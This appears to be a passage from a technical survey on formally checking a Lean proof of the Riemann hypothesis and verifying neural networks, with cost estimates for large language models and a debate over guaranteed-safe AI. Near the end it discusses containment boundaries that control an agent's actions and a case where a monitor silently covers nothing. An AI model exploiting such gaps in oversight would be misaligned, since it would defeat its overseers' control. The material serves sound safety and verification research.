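**The set theory.** For the Riemann hypothesis, it is enough that Lean's logic is consistent. Maier reports that volunteers combined the new proof with earlier Lean work to prove Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the hypothesis. For every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of its divisors is less than

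e^γ × n × ln(ln n)

where e^γ is about 1.781. For example, the divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,880.

If the Riemann hypothesis were false, some number would violate Robin's inequality, and a long enough calculation would confirm this. Lean could turn that calculation into a proof, which would contradict the existing proof of the inequality. So if Lean's logic is consistent and the existing proof follows its rules, the hypothesis is true. A reader needs to believe only that assuming inaccessible cardinals exist leads to no contradiction, not that they actually exist.

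The official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, which is written in Lean, so a bug in the kernel could have let a false correctness theorem through. For a false Riemann proof to be accepted, con-leche would also have to contain an error, and the Riemann proof would have to trigger it. Anyone can reduce the risk further by rechecking con-leche's correctness proof with nanoda, which shares no code with the official kernel.

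As de Moura describes it, con-leche's theorem is about environments, but a user wants to know about the file an environment was built from. If the code that reads the file built the wrong environment, con-leche could correctly accept a theorem that differs from the one in the file, as drat-trim does when it misreads −010. Nanoda's separately written reader offers some protection against mistakes in con-leche's reader. The program that writes the export could also introduce errors. Dozens of people produced the same export from Alpöge's code, which rules out a damaged copy but not a fault in the export program they all used.

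### Libraries of a billion lines

The Riemann proof was small enough to check in one piece, but de Moura's warning that the present method will not scale concerns libraries of more than a billion lines. If everything grew in proportion to the number of lines, the Riemann figures would become:

| | Riemann proof, 17 million lines | A library of 1 billion lines |
|---|---|---|
| Export file | 61.6 gigabytes | 3.6 terabytes |
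| Memory for con-leche | About 50 gigabytes | About 2.9 terabytes |
| con-leche on 64 threads | 3 minutes 15 seconds | 3.2 hours |
| nanoda on 80 threads | 27 minutes 42 seconds | 27 hours |

These are rough estimates, because some lines of Lean produce much longer proofs than others. They suggest memory would become a problem before time did. A single three-hour check is reasonable, but few computers have 2.9 terabytes of memory. A library under active development also changes many times a day, and the current method rechecks everything after each change.

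De Moura wants binary export files, which would save space, and a way to recheck only what has changed, which would save the most work. Rechecking this way would require the checker to rely on stored results for everything else. The Flyspeck team accepted a similar risk when they used saved fingerprints to join 600 sessions. A verified checker would keep its full guarantee only if its correctness proof also covered the stored results and how the checker decides that a part has not changed.

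## Running neural networks inside proof assistants

The Riemann proof is mostly logical argument, while proofs about neural networks are mostly calculation. A trained network is a long list of numbers, and running it consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding.

A kernel evaluates a neural network like any other program. The user writes the network's weights into a definition, and the kernel checks a theorem such as "this image gets the label 3" by running the network, just as it checks by computation that 2048 is even.

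### From one neuron to a digit classifier

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a further number called the bias, and applies a threshold. The most common threshold, ReLU, replaces a negative result with 0 and leaves other results alone. Take a neuron with weights 2, −1 and 3 and bias −4. For the inputs 3, 5 and 2 it gives

2 × 3 + (−1) × 5 + 3 × 2 − 4 = 3

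and ReLU leaves the 3 unchanged. If the first input is 1 instead of 3, the sum is −1 and the output is 0. Each run takes three multiplications, three additions and a comparison.

A layer is a group of neurons that share the same inputs. A small classifier for handwritten digits might have 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, then 128 neurons, then 10 outputs, one for each digit. The first layer takes 784 × 128 = 100,352 multiplications and the second takes 128 × 10 = 1,280, for a total of 101,632. The classifier also does the same number of additions, 128 thresholds, and 9 comparisons to find the largest output.

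The Coq proof about a 400-by-400 matrix, described earlier, gives an idea of how long this would take. The Cholesky algorithm needs about 10.7 million multiplications for a matrix of that size. If the classifier ran at the same speed, the times would be roughly:

| Evaluator | One image | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal kernel, at a millisecond per multiplication | 1.7 minutes | 12 days |
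| Coq's bytecode machine, imitated floats | 0.7 seconds | 1.9 hours |
| Coq's bytecode machine, hardware floats | 0.03 seconds | 5 minutes |

A kernel with a good evaluator could therefore run a network of this size without difficulty.

### Theorems about many inputs at once

A theorem about one image is of little use, since anyone can run the network on that image. People usually want to know that a small change to every pixel cannot change the label. This covers far too many images to try one at a time, so the proof has to work with bounds, as Flyspeck's did.

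If each input to the neuron above can be up to 1 higher or lower, the result before the threshold is at least 2 × 2 − 6 + 3 × 1 − 4 = −3 and at most 2 × 4 − 4 + 3 × 3 − 4 = 9. The output is therefore between 0 and 9. Each weight requires two multiplications, one for each limit, so the digit classifier requires 203,264 multiplications.

These limits are often too loose to be useful. Consider a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Each term is at most 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never both positive. There are two common ways to prove the better limit:

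- Split into cases. If x ≥ 0, the sum is x, and if x ≤ 0, it is −x. Both are at most 1.
- Use sloping limits. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these gives 1.

The CROWN family of methods bounds a network's outputs with linear functions of its inputs. These bounds are quick to compute but may still be too loose on larger networks. With exact arithmetic, splitting into cases by whether each undecided ReLU is active or inactive eventually settles whether a ReLU network's outputs can violate a set of linear constraints, but 128 undecided ReLUs could produce up to 2¹²⁸ cases.

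The kernel can evaluate whatever calculation a theorem needs, users can trust compiled code to do it, or an outside program can supply a certificate. A certificate still needs a checker, which runs either in the kernel or as compiled code. None of the times reported below comes from a kernel evaluating a network.

### MLCert: a theorem that does not need the network to run

A network can do well on its training images and badly on new ones. MLCert, a Coq system that Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, describe, proves a limit on this gap. If m training images are independent random samples, the probability that true accuracy falls more than ε below training accuracy is at most

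N × e^(−2ε²m)

where N is the number of different networks that the weights could describe. The exponential is the limit for one network chosen in advance. Training could have picked any of the N, so the theorem multiplies by N.

The test network had 784 inputs, 10 neurons and 10 outputs, or 7,940 weights. With 2-bit weights and some scaling numbers, 15,944 bits describe it, so N is 2¹⁵⁹⁴⁴. Bagnall and Stewart trained it on 240,000 images of digits and kept another 40,000 for testing. These are the accuracies they could guarantee, with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of error:

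| Weights | Accuracy in training | Guaranteed from training images | Guaranteed from test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 92.5% | 77% | 91% |
| 16-bit | 95.8% | 53% | 94% |

The test images give a stronger guarantee because training did not use them, so N drops out of the formula. The guarantee from training images weakens quickly as networks grow. For the 784–128–10 classifier with 16-bit weights and the same 240,000 images, ε is about 1.5, which guarantees nothing because the gap can never exceed 100 percentage points.

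Coq's kernel checked the general formula, but Bagnall and Stewart measured the accuracy with compiled code. They extracted the network from Coq, fed it images with a small unverified program and averaged the results with a Python script. The kernel could not have run this network because MLCert introduces its vectors and floating-point operations as axioms, with no definitions to evaluate. Anyone relying on the 77% figure therefore has to trust the measured 92.5% as well as the theorem.

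### Isabelle and Imandra

Brucker and Stell's (2023) Isabelle/HOL tools import trained networks and support proofs of safety or correctness properties, according to *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026). As with other Isabelle calculations, running an imported network means either rewriting by inference or trusting generated code.

The Imandra project uses certificates from Marabou, an outside solver that searches a given region for an input that produces a forbidden output. If there is none, Marabou returns a proof in the form of a tree. Each branching point splits a threshold into its two cases. Each leaf has multipliers for the remaining inequalities, which add up to a contradiction when scaled by them, as with linear programs. In the example above, with outputs of 3/2 or more forbidden, the tree would have two leaves. At one of them, x ≤ 1 contradicts x ≥ 3/2.

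Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, note that network verifiers are complex and error-prone, so their proofs need a separate check. One such verifier, Marabou, already had a checker in C++. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a new one in Imandra, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, so rounding cannot affect the verdict, and Imandra can translate it into OCaml for speed. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, report a full proof that the certificate checking is correct.

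Isac, Refaeli and colleagues note in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that the certificates tend to be extremely large, which limits their use. Every extra split can double the number of leaves, and each leaf needs its own multipliers.

### TorchLean

TorchLean lets users define, train and analyse networks in Lean, with commands like those of PyTorch, a Python library. It turns a supported network into a graph of basic operations such as "multiply by this matrix" or "apply ReLU". The same graph can then run on real numbers in a proof, on intervals to compute bounds, or on floating-point numbers. George and colleagues intend this to prevent the common mistake of verifying an exported copy of a network that differs from the one in use.

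Lean's kernel cannot evaluate arithmetic on Lean's ordinary floating-point numbers, even 1.5 + 1.5, because compiled code performs the operations and the logic does not define their results. TorchLean therefore defines its own 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, called IEEE32Exec, bit by bit inside Lean. George and colleagues proved that each basic operation gives the exact answer correctly rounded, as long as nothing overflows.

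The main timing comes from a network that controls a machine. A second network calculates a quantity that should keep falling as the machine settles, as energy does in a swinging pendulum with friction. One stage searches for states where this quantity does not fall as it should and adjusts the networks to remove them. With the same starting weights and settings, that stage took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and about 1,212 seconds with IEEE32Exec, or about 80,000 times as long. The two runs did not match exactly. Nine of PyTorch's ten candidate states had a positive loss, the score that the search is meant to raise, compared with seven of Lean's.

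Part of the gap must come from PyTorch's years of optimization rather than from the float model. But the 1,212 seconds is the time for an ordinary Lean program, and the kernel would probably take even longer to evaluate the same definitions.

The digit classifier is much smaller. It has 64 inputs and 10 outputs with no layer between them, so it needs only 640 multiplications. It labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly. An outside program calculated limits on the ten outputs when every input can change by up to 0.02. For 318 images, a Lean checker confirmed that the right label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average.

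At least 31 images were therefore labelled correctly but not certified. Some of them may still keep their correct label under every small change, because the test compares one score at its lowest with another at its highest, and there may be no single change to the image that produces both.

TorchLean's results on a standard competition benchmark need more careful reading. They cover 30 questions about networks that read handwritten digits:

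| Where the limits were calculated | Method | Proved safe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.05 seconds |
| Lean | CROWN, aimed at the question asked | 6 of 30 | 22.60 seconds |
| Lean | CROWN with adjustable slopes | 6 of 30 | 14.21 seconds |
| Outside program, ordinary processor | CROWN with adjustable slopes | 13 of 30 | 8.39 seconds |
| Outside program, graphics processor | CROWN with adjustable slopes | 13 of 30 | 7.67 seconds |

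No kernel checked the arithmetic behind the six results that George and colleagues describe as "Lean-verified". For this benchmark, the Lean program recalculated the limits with Lean's fast 64-bit runtime floats, which are opaque to the kernel. Relying on these results means trusting compiled code, much as with native_decide.

Another weakness is that runtime floats normally round to the nearest available number, so a calculated upper limit can be slightly below the true one. IEEE32Exec can avoid this by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. TorchLean's proof that its interval method is sound does not cover a run in arithmetic the logic cannot describe. The six results are good evidence that the networks are safe on those questions, but they are not theorems in the sense that the Four Color Theorem is.

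George and colleagues are open about such limits elsewhere. They reserve "proved" for Lean theorems and use "checked" for results from a Lean program. They also prove that FlashAttention, a fast method for a central step in language models, equals the standard method. Their Lean version of FlashAttention leaves out the details that make it fast and computes the standard formula, so the equality holds by definition. The theorem provides no evidence about the graphics-processor code that people run.

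### Real-number proofs and rounded networks

Marabou's questions, like most verification work, treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but deployed networks round nearly every result. A 32-bit float keeps 24 binary digits, so above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it cannot represent odd numbers. Suppose a neuron adds 16,777,216, 1 and 1 and then subtracts 16,777,216. The exact answer is 2. The computer may get either of these:

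- (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216 at each step, so the neuron outputs 0.
- 16,777,216 + (1 + 1) is exactly 16,777,218, so the neuron outputs 2.

A correct proof over the real numbers that this neuron's output is positive would not hold for a machine that adds in the first order. Graphics processors make this worse because they split a long sum among many small processors and can combine the parts in an order that depends on timing or on which version of a routine the library uses. The same network can then give slightly different outputs for the same image.

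The numbers in this example are extreme, but the problem has practical consequences. George and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who in 2020 exploited rounding errors to break networks that verifiers had certified as robust. They also cite Szász and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network and still be wrong about the deployed one.

A float model in the logic closes only part of this gap, because someone still has to show that the hardware agrees with it. TorchLean makes this agreement an explicit assumption in any theorem about a deployed network. The machine's additions, multiplications and thresholds must match IEEE32Exec, and the user has to specify details such as the order of sums. Functions such as the exponential are harder, because the IEEE standard does not fix their exact results and libraries differ. A theorem about which label a classifier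 picks can often avoid this problem, since the final exponentials do not change which score is largest.

### Fractions, integers or modelled floats

The choice of number format decides both how much work the checker has to do and which network the theorem is about.

| Format | Cost in a proof assistant | Which network the theorem describes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | High, because numbers get longer with every layer | The ideal network with no rounding |
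| Fixed-point integers | Low, because numbers stay short | A network deployed with the same integers and rounding rules |
| Modelled floats | Very high, because every operation must imitate the hardware | A deployed floating-point network, if the hardware and the order of sums match |

The weights can be converted to exact fractions without loss, because every finite 32-bit float is a whole number of at most 24 binary digits times a power of 2. But the product of two such whole numbers can have up to 48 digits, and each further layer adds about 24 more, plus some for the sums. To apply a result proved with exact fractions to the deployed network, the user also needs a proven limit on that network's total rounding error.

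Fixed-point arithmetic stores each weight as a whole number of 256ths, so 0.37 becomes 95. With 8-bit weights and pixels, the sum of the first layer's 784 products has an absolute value below 26 million, which fits easily in a 32-bit integer. The sum is exact, so the order of addition doesn't matter. The network has to scale the numbers back down after each layer, so its definition must include a rounding rule. Lean and Rocq both have fast built-in integers, which suit this format well.

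Rocq's hardware floats are much faster than modelled floats, but they use 64 bits, while most neural networks use 32 or fewer.

Fixed-point integers are the best choice for a kernel if the designers also deploy the network in that form. If they deploy a floating-point version, the theorem is about a different network. Using very few bits also reduces accuracy somewhat. In MLCert's tests, the network with 2-bit weights labelled 92.6% of test images correctly, compared with 95.7% for 16-bit weights. Binarized networks allow each neuron only two values, so SAT solvers can work on them directly, and the verified SAT checkers described earlier can check the proofs.

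## What checking would cost for networks with billions of parameters

The digit classifier in the previous section needs about 100,000 multiplications per image. A language model with 7 billion parameters needs about 7 billion multiplications per token, which is a word or piece of a word. Nearly all the parameters are weights, and the model uses each weight once per token, in one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 14 billion operations. Attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones, adds more work as the text gets longer, but the estimates below ignore it.

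### One answer to one prompt

| Operations checked per second | Comparable engine | One token | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Coq's bytecode machine with imitated floats | 39 hours | 4.4 years |
| 10 million | Coq with hardware floats | 23 minutes | 16 days |
| 1 billion | Ordinary compiled code on one processor core | 14 seconds | 3.9 hours |

The first two comparisons come from the Coq proof about a 400-by-400 matrix, which takes about 21 million operations. Coq did roughly 300,000 operations a second with floats emulated in software, 7 million in bytecode with hardware floats, and 19 million in native code, so the first row is somewhat pessimistic. A minimal kernel doing a thousand multiplications a second would need 81 days for one token.

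The weights also have to fit in memory. They take up 7 gigabytes as 8-bit integers. As ten-character decimal numerals, they would take up 70 gigabytes, slightly more than the 61.6-gigabyte export file of the Riemann proof. A kernel that built a separate 100-byte object for each weight would need 700 gigabytes. Eight-bit weights have only 256 possible values, so the kernel could keep one copy of each numeral, but a list would still need an entry for every weight. At 16 bytes per entry, the list would take up 112 gigabytes.

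Recording the calculation for a simpler checker would take far more space. At 10 bytes per operation, each token would add 140 gigabytes to the record, and about 1,400 tokens would take up as much storage as the 200-terabyte Pythagorean triples proof.

With a fast evaluator and a large machine, someone could prove in a few hours or weeks what a 7-billion-parameter model answers to one prompt. Proving something about every prompt by running each one is impossible. If the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion two-token prompts. One processor core would take about 2,200 years to run them all, though a graphics processor doing 100 trillion operations a second could finish in about eight days. But there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts, and a billion machines, each running a billion prompts a second, would need about 3 × 10²¹ years.

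### Bound propagation and depth

Interval arithmetic and CROWN are forms of bound propagation, which carries limits through a network layer by layer to cover a whole region of inputs at once. One pass with interval arithmetic takes about 28 billion operations per token, twice as many as running the network. At 10 million operations a second, each token would take 47 minutes.

The limits get looser with every layer. Suppose each layer turns a pair of numbers (x, y) into

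((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2)

which rotates the point by 45 degrees. If x and y both start between −1 and 1, eight layers make a full turn and bring every point back to where it began. Interval arithmetic treats the two numbers as independent and widens the limits by a factor of √2 at each layer. After eight layers it gives −16 to 16, and after 32 layers −65,536 to 65,536.

CROWN follows linear functions exactly, so it would lose no precision in this example. But it has to replace each threshold with sloping limits, and the resulting errors can build up in a similar way. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have other steps that linear arithmetic cannot express exactly. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) names softmax, which turns scores into proportions, and layer normalization, which rescales a layer's numbers to a standard size.

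Layer normalization stops the limits from growing forever. After rescaling, the squares of a layer's d numbers add up to d, and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this to show that none of the numbers can be larger than √(d − 1), however deep the network is. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, that limit is about 64. A typical number there has a size of about 1, so a proof that can establish only this limit gives almost no information about the layer.

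Loose limits never make the method accept a false claim, but they can keep it from certifying a true one. To measure this effect, *Certified Mechanistic Edits* also searches for inputs that break each claim. The largest change a network can withstand lies between the largest change the method can certify and the smallest one found to break the claim.

An annual competition compares the leading tools on the same questions. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report these results for the winner, α,β-CROWN:

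| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| An image classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Two sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |

VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, and a 7-billion-parameter model is about 50 times as large. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) still lists VGGNet16 as the largest. Some of the 18 questions about VGGNet16 allow a change to only one pixel, while others allow changes to the whole image.

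The transformers are a better guide to language models, and they were much harder to verify for their size. Although they have only two or three layers and their designers had replaced layer normalization with something simpler, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 questions unresolved.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That may be real progress, but the designers had removed most questions for which a search could find a counterexample, so a tool that wrongly answered "safe" would rarely have lost points. On other benchmarks, the organizers marked ten of ACT's answers, and even one of α,β-CROWN's, as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The competition does not yet require proofs for "safe" verdicts, though Ladner and colleagues call this a long-term goal.

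Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the networks become less accurate. One of the competition's image classifiers, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 to every pixel, labels 83.5% of ordinary images correctly. The same design trained for changes of 8/255 labels 57.2% correctly. Making the network bigger does not necessarily help. A wider version of the first classifier is slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but α,β-CROWN certified fewer of its answers (60.3% instead of 66.0%) and ran out of time on more than twice as many.

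For a language model, it is also unclear which region to check. A slightly altered image is still an image, but most points between the numerical codes of two tokens represent no text. The sentence benchmark deals with this by paraphrasing a sentence many times, converting each version to 30 numbers and drawing the smallest box that contains the results. A verifier then checks whether a classifier gives every point in the box the right label. The benchmark uses two classifiers, one that recognizes people asking whether they are talking to a robot and one that deals with medical questions. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, and in 61% of them the classifier mislabeled at least one point in the box. The check did not cover the much larger language model that converts the sentences to numbers.

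### Compact proofs

Someone who understands how a network works may be able to prove something about it without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a tiny one-layer transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. It has about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all for comparison.

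Each of their proofs has two parts:

- a general argument that a certain program never returns more than the true accuracy of any network of this design
- a record of running that program on one particular network.

This is computational reflection again, and nearly all of the proof's length is in the second part.

The researchers first worked out what the network does. It gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so 50 gets nearly 500 times as much as 45. The order of the numbers hardly matters. One proof uses these facts to examine only inputs with at most three different values, and makes worst-case assumptions about the rest. These are the averages over 151 trained networks:

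| Proof | Operations | Time at 10 million a second | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 163 days | 99.9% |
| Inputs with at most three different values | 34 million | 3.4 seconds | 95.3% |
| Fuller use of the explanation | 2 million | 0.2 seconds | 70.2% |

The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is only 16 times shorter than the second and loses another 25 points.

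Proofs lose accuracy because the explanation doesn't cover the small, noise-like irregularities in the network's weights. A proof has to allow for these combining in the worst possible way. A hundred random errors of size 1 typically add up to about 10, but the worst case is 100. Gross and colleagues call the build-up of such errors a key challenge for the method, and the problem gets worse in networks with more layers.

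They also had to write the general arguments by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activity in many layers of the first with a single list of features, and a fixed procedure could turn its description into a proof. The error after each layer is at most

K × (error after the previous layer) + (new error)

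where K measures how much the layer can magnify a difference. If K were 2 and every layer added an error of 1, the limit after 32 layers would be about 4.3 billion.

The real errors were also too large. For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the procedure gave a meaningful limit within a single layer of one type but none for the whole model. According to the paper, the method is not yet practical for large models. The paper also summarizes more encouraging work by Wu and colleagues, in which a more detailed explanation of small networks that do algebra gave a tighter guarantee without a longer proof.

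### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A company can prove that it ran a particular model without anyone repeating the run. It publishes a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the model's weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produced that answer. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

Random tests make such proofs quick to check. Suppose the claim is that multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, A and B, gives C. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes 69 billion multiplications. A sceptic can instead choose a random list of 4,096 numbers, r, and test whether A(Br) = Cr, which takes about 50 million. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime p and each number in r is equally likely to be any of the p possible values, a wrong C passes the test with probability at most 1/p. Cryptographic proofs use more elaborate tests of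 this kind, and the commitments prevent the company from changing its numbers after it learns the test.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives figures for zkLLM, an earlier system, on the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B. The proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check, and its size was 183 kilobytes. The paper's own protocol reveals the values along a path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, but the proof is about 3.4 megabytes, and each check leaves most of the calculation unexamined.

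Other systems aim at larger models or shorter waits:

- *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof of about 7 kilobytes for each layer, for layers up to 768 numbers wide, so that many machines can work on the layers at once.
- *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework designed to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with a proof size and checking time that do not grow with the model.
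- *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers training instead of inference, for models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Its proving times are sums of separate measurements for each type of operation, on artificial data, so they are estimates for a full run.

A proof assistant's kernel could not accept one of these proofs as it stands, because passing the check does not logically imply that the claim is true. The random tests leave a tiny chance of error, and the commitments are secure only if certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. A user could add the claim as an axiom, as native_decide does with the results of compiled code.

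These proofs don't show whether an answer is safe. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, a valid proof shows only that this model gave that advice.

### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want proofs that an AI system will behave safely. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that it would soon be feasible to build AI systems that provably meet human requirements, with AI doing much of the verification, and that no other approach could guarantee control. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three components:

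- a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states the property the system must satisfy
- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification in the world model.

The world model can leave out a lot, but it should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, overstate risks rather than understate them.

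In 2026, Claude helped find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no person could read, and independent programs checked it within hours. This supports part of this programme, because finding and checking enormous proofs is no longer the obstacle it was in 2023.

Sceptics reply that checking speed was never the obstacle. One obstacle is specifying what to prove about the model. *Containment Verification* (2026) avoids this by proving a property of the boundary that controls an agent's actions, and nothing about the model itself. The proof holds whatever the model outputs, provided that every action goes through the boundary. But the paper puts truthfulness and non-deception outside its scope, because judging them requires interpreting the model's output.

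Even a simple specification can fail silently. For example, a system that monitors no actions satisfies the rule "every monitored action is safe." *Containment Verification* describes a failure of this kind, in which the verifier accepts the proof and three further checks pass even though nothing monitors the running system.

A short argument for networks of this size is also missing. Gross and colleagues had an exact specification (accuracy at finding the largest of four numbers) and a network they largely understood, but their shortest proofs still guaranteed much less accuracy than the network had.

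*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) raises a more sweeping objection. It argues that no fixed verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify every policy-compliant case once the cases are complex enough. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. This limit matters less in practice because developers only need to verify the systems they build, and they can choose designs that make this easier. Similarly, no algorithm can compute every Busy Beaver value, but the Coq proof settled all the five-state machines.

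The advocates' best answer is to check what an AI system produces instead of the network itself. People could trust the Riemann proof without verifying Claude. The same approach works for software, circuit designs and schedules, as long as someone can state what a correct result is, and it avoids checking the network's 14 billion operations per token. It does not help with open-ended advice or conversation, where nobody has such a statement. For those uses the sceptics currently have the stronger case. A checker that is 10,000 times faster would cut 39 hours to 14 seconds, but someone would still have to write a formula for "does not deceive".

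### What carries over from mathematics

Proofs about networks involve the same choice between checking speed and the amount of trusted code as the proof of the Four Color Theorem. Computational reflection also works for networks. Gross and colleagues used the same general arguments for all 151 of their networks and only had to rerun the programs.

Certificates carry over less well. McConnell and colleagues require a certifying algorithm to find a certificate for every correct answer, and bound propagation cannot do this. Splitting the problem into cases, as the largest SAT proofs did, can supply some of the missing certificates. But only about 23 successive two-way splits produce as many cases as the 10.3 million cubes in the Schur number proof, and a large network can have millions of thresholds that might need a split.

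A theorem in Mathlib stays proved, and thousands of later proofs can rely on it. But further training can change every weight in a network, and limits calculated for the old weights do not apply to the new ones unless the proof allowed for the change. De Moura's plan to recheck only what has changed in very large libraries would therefore save little for networks. A developer who released a new version every month would have to repeat the whole calculation every month.
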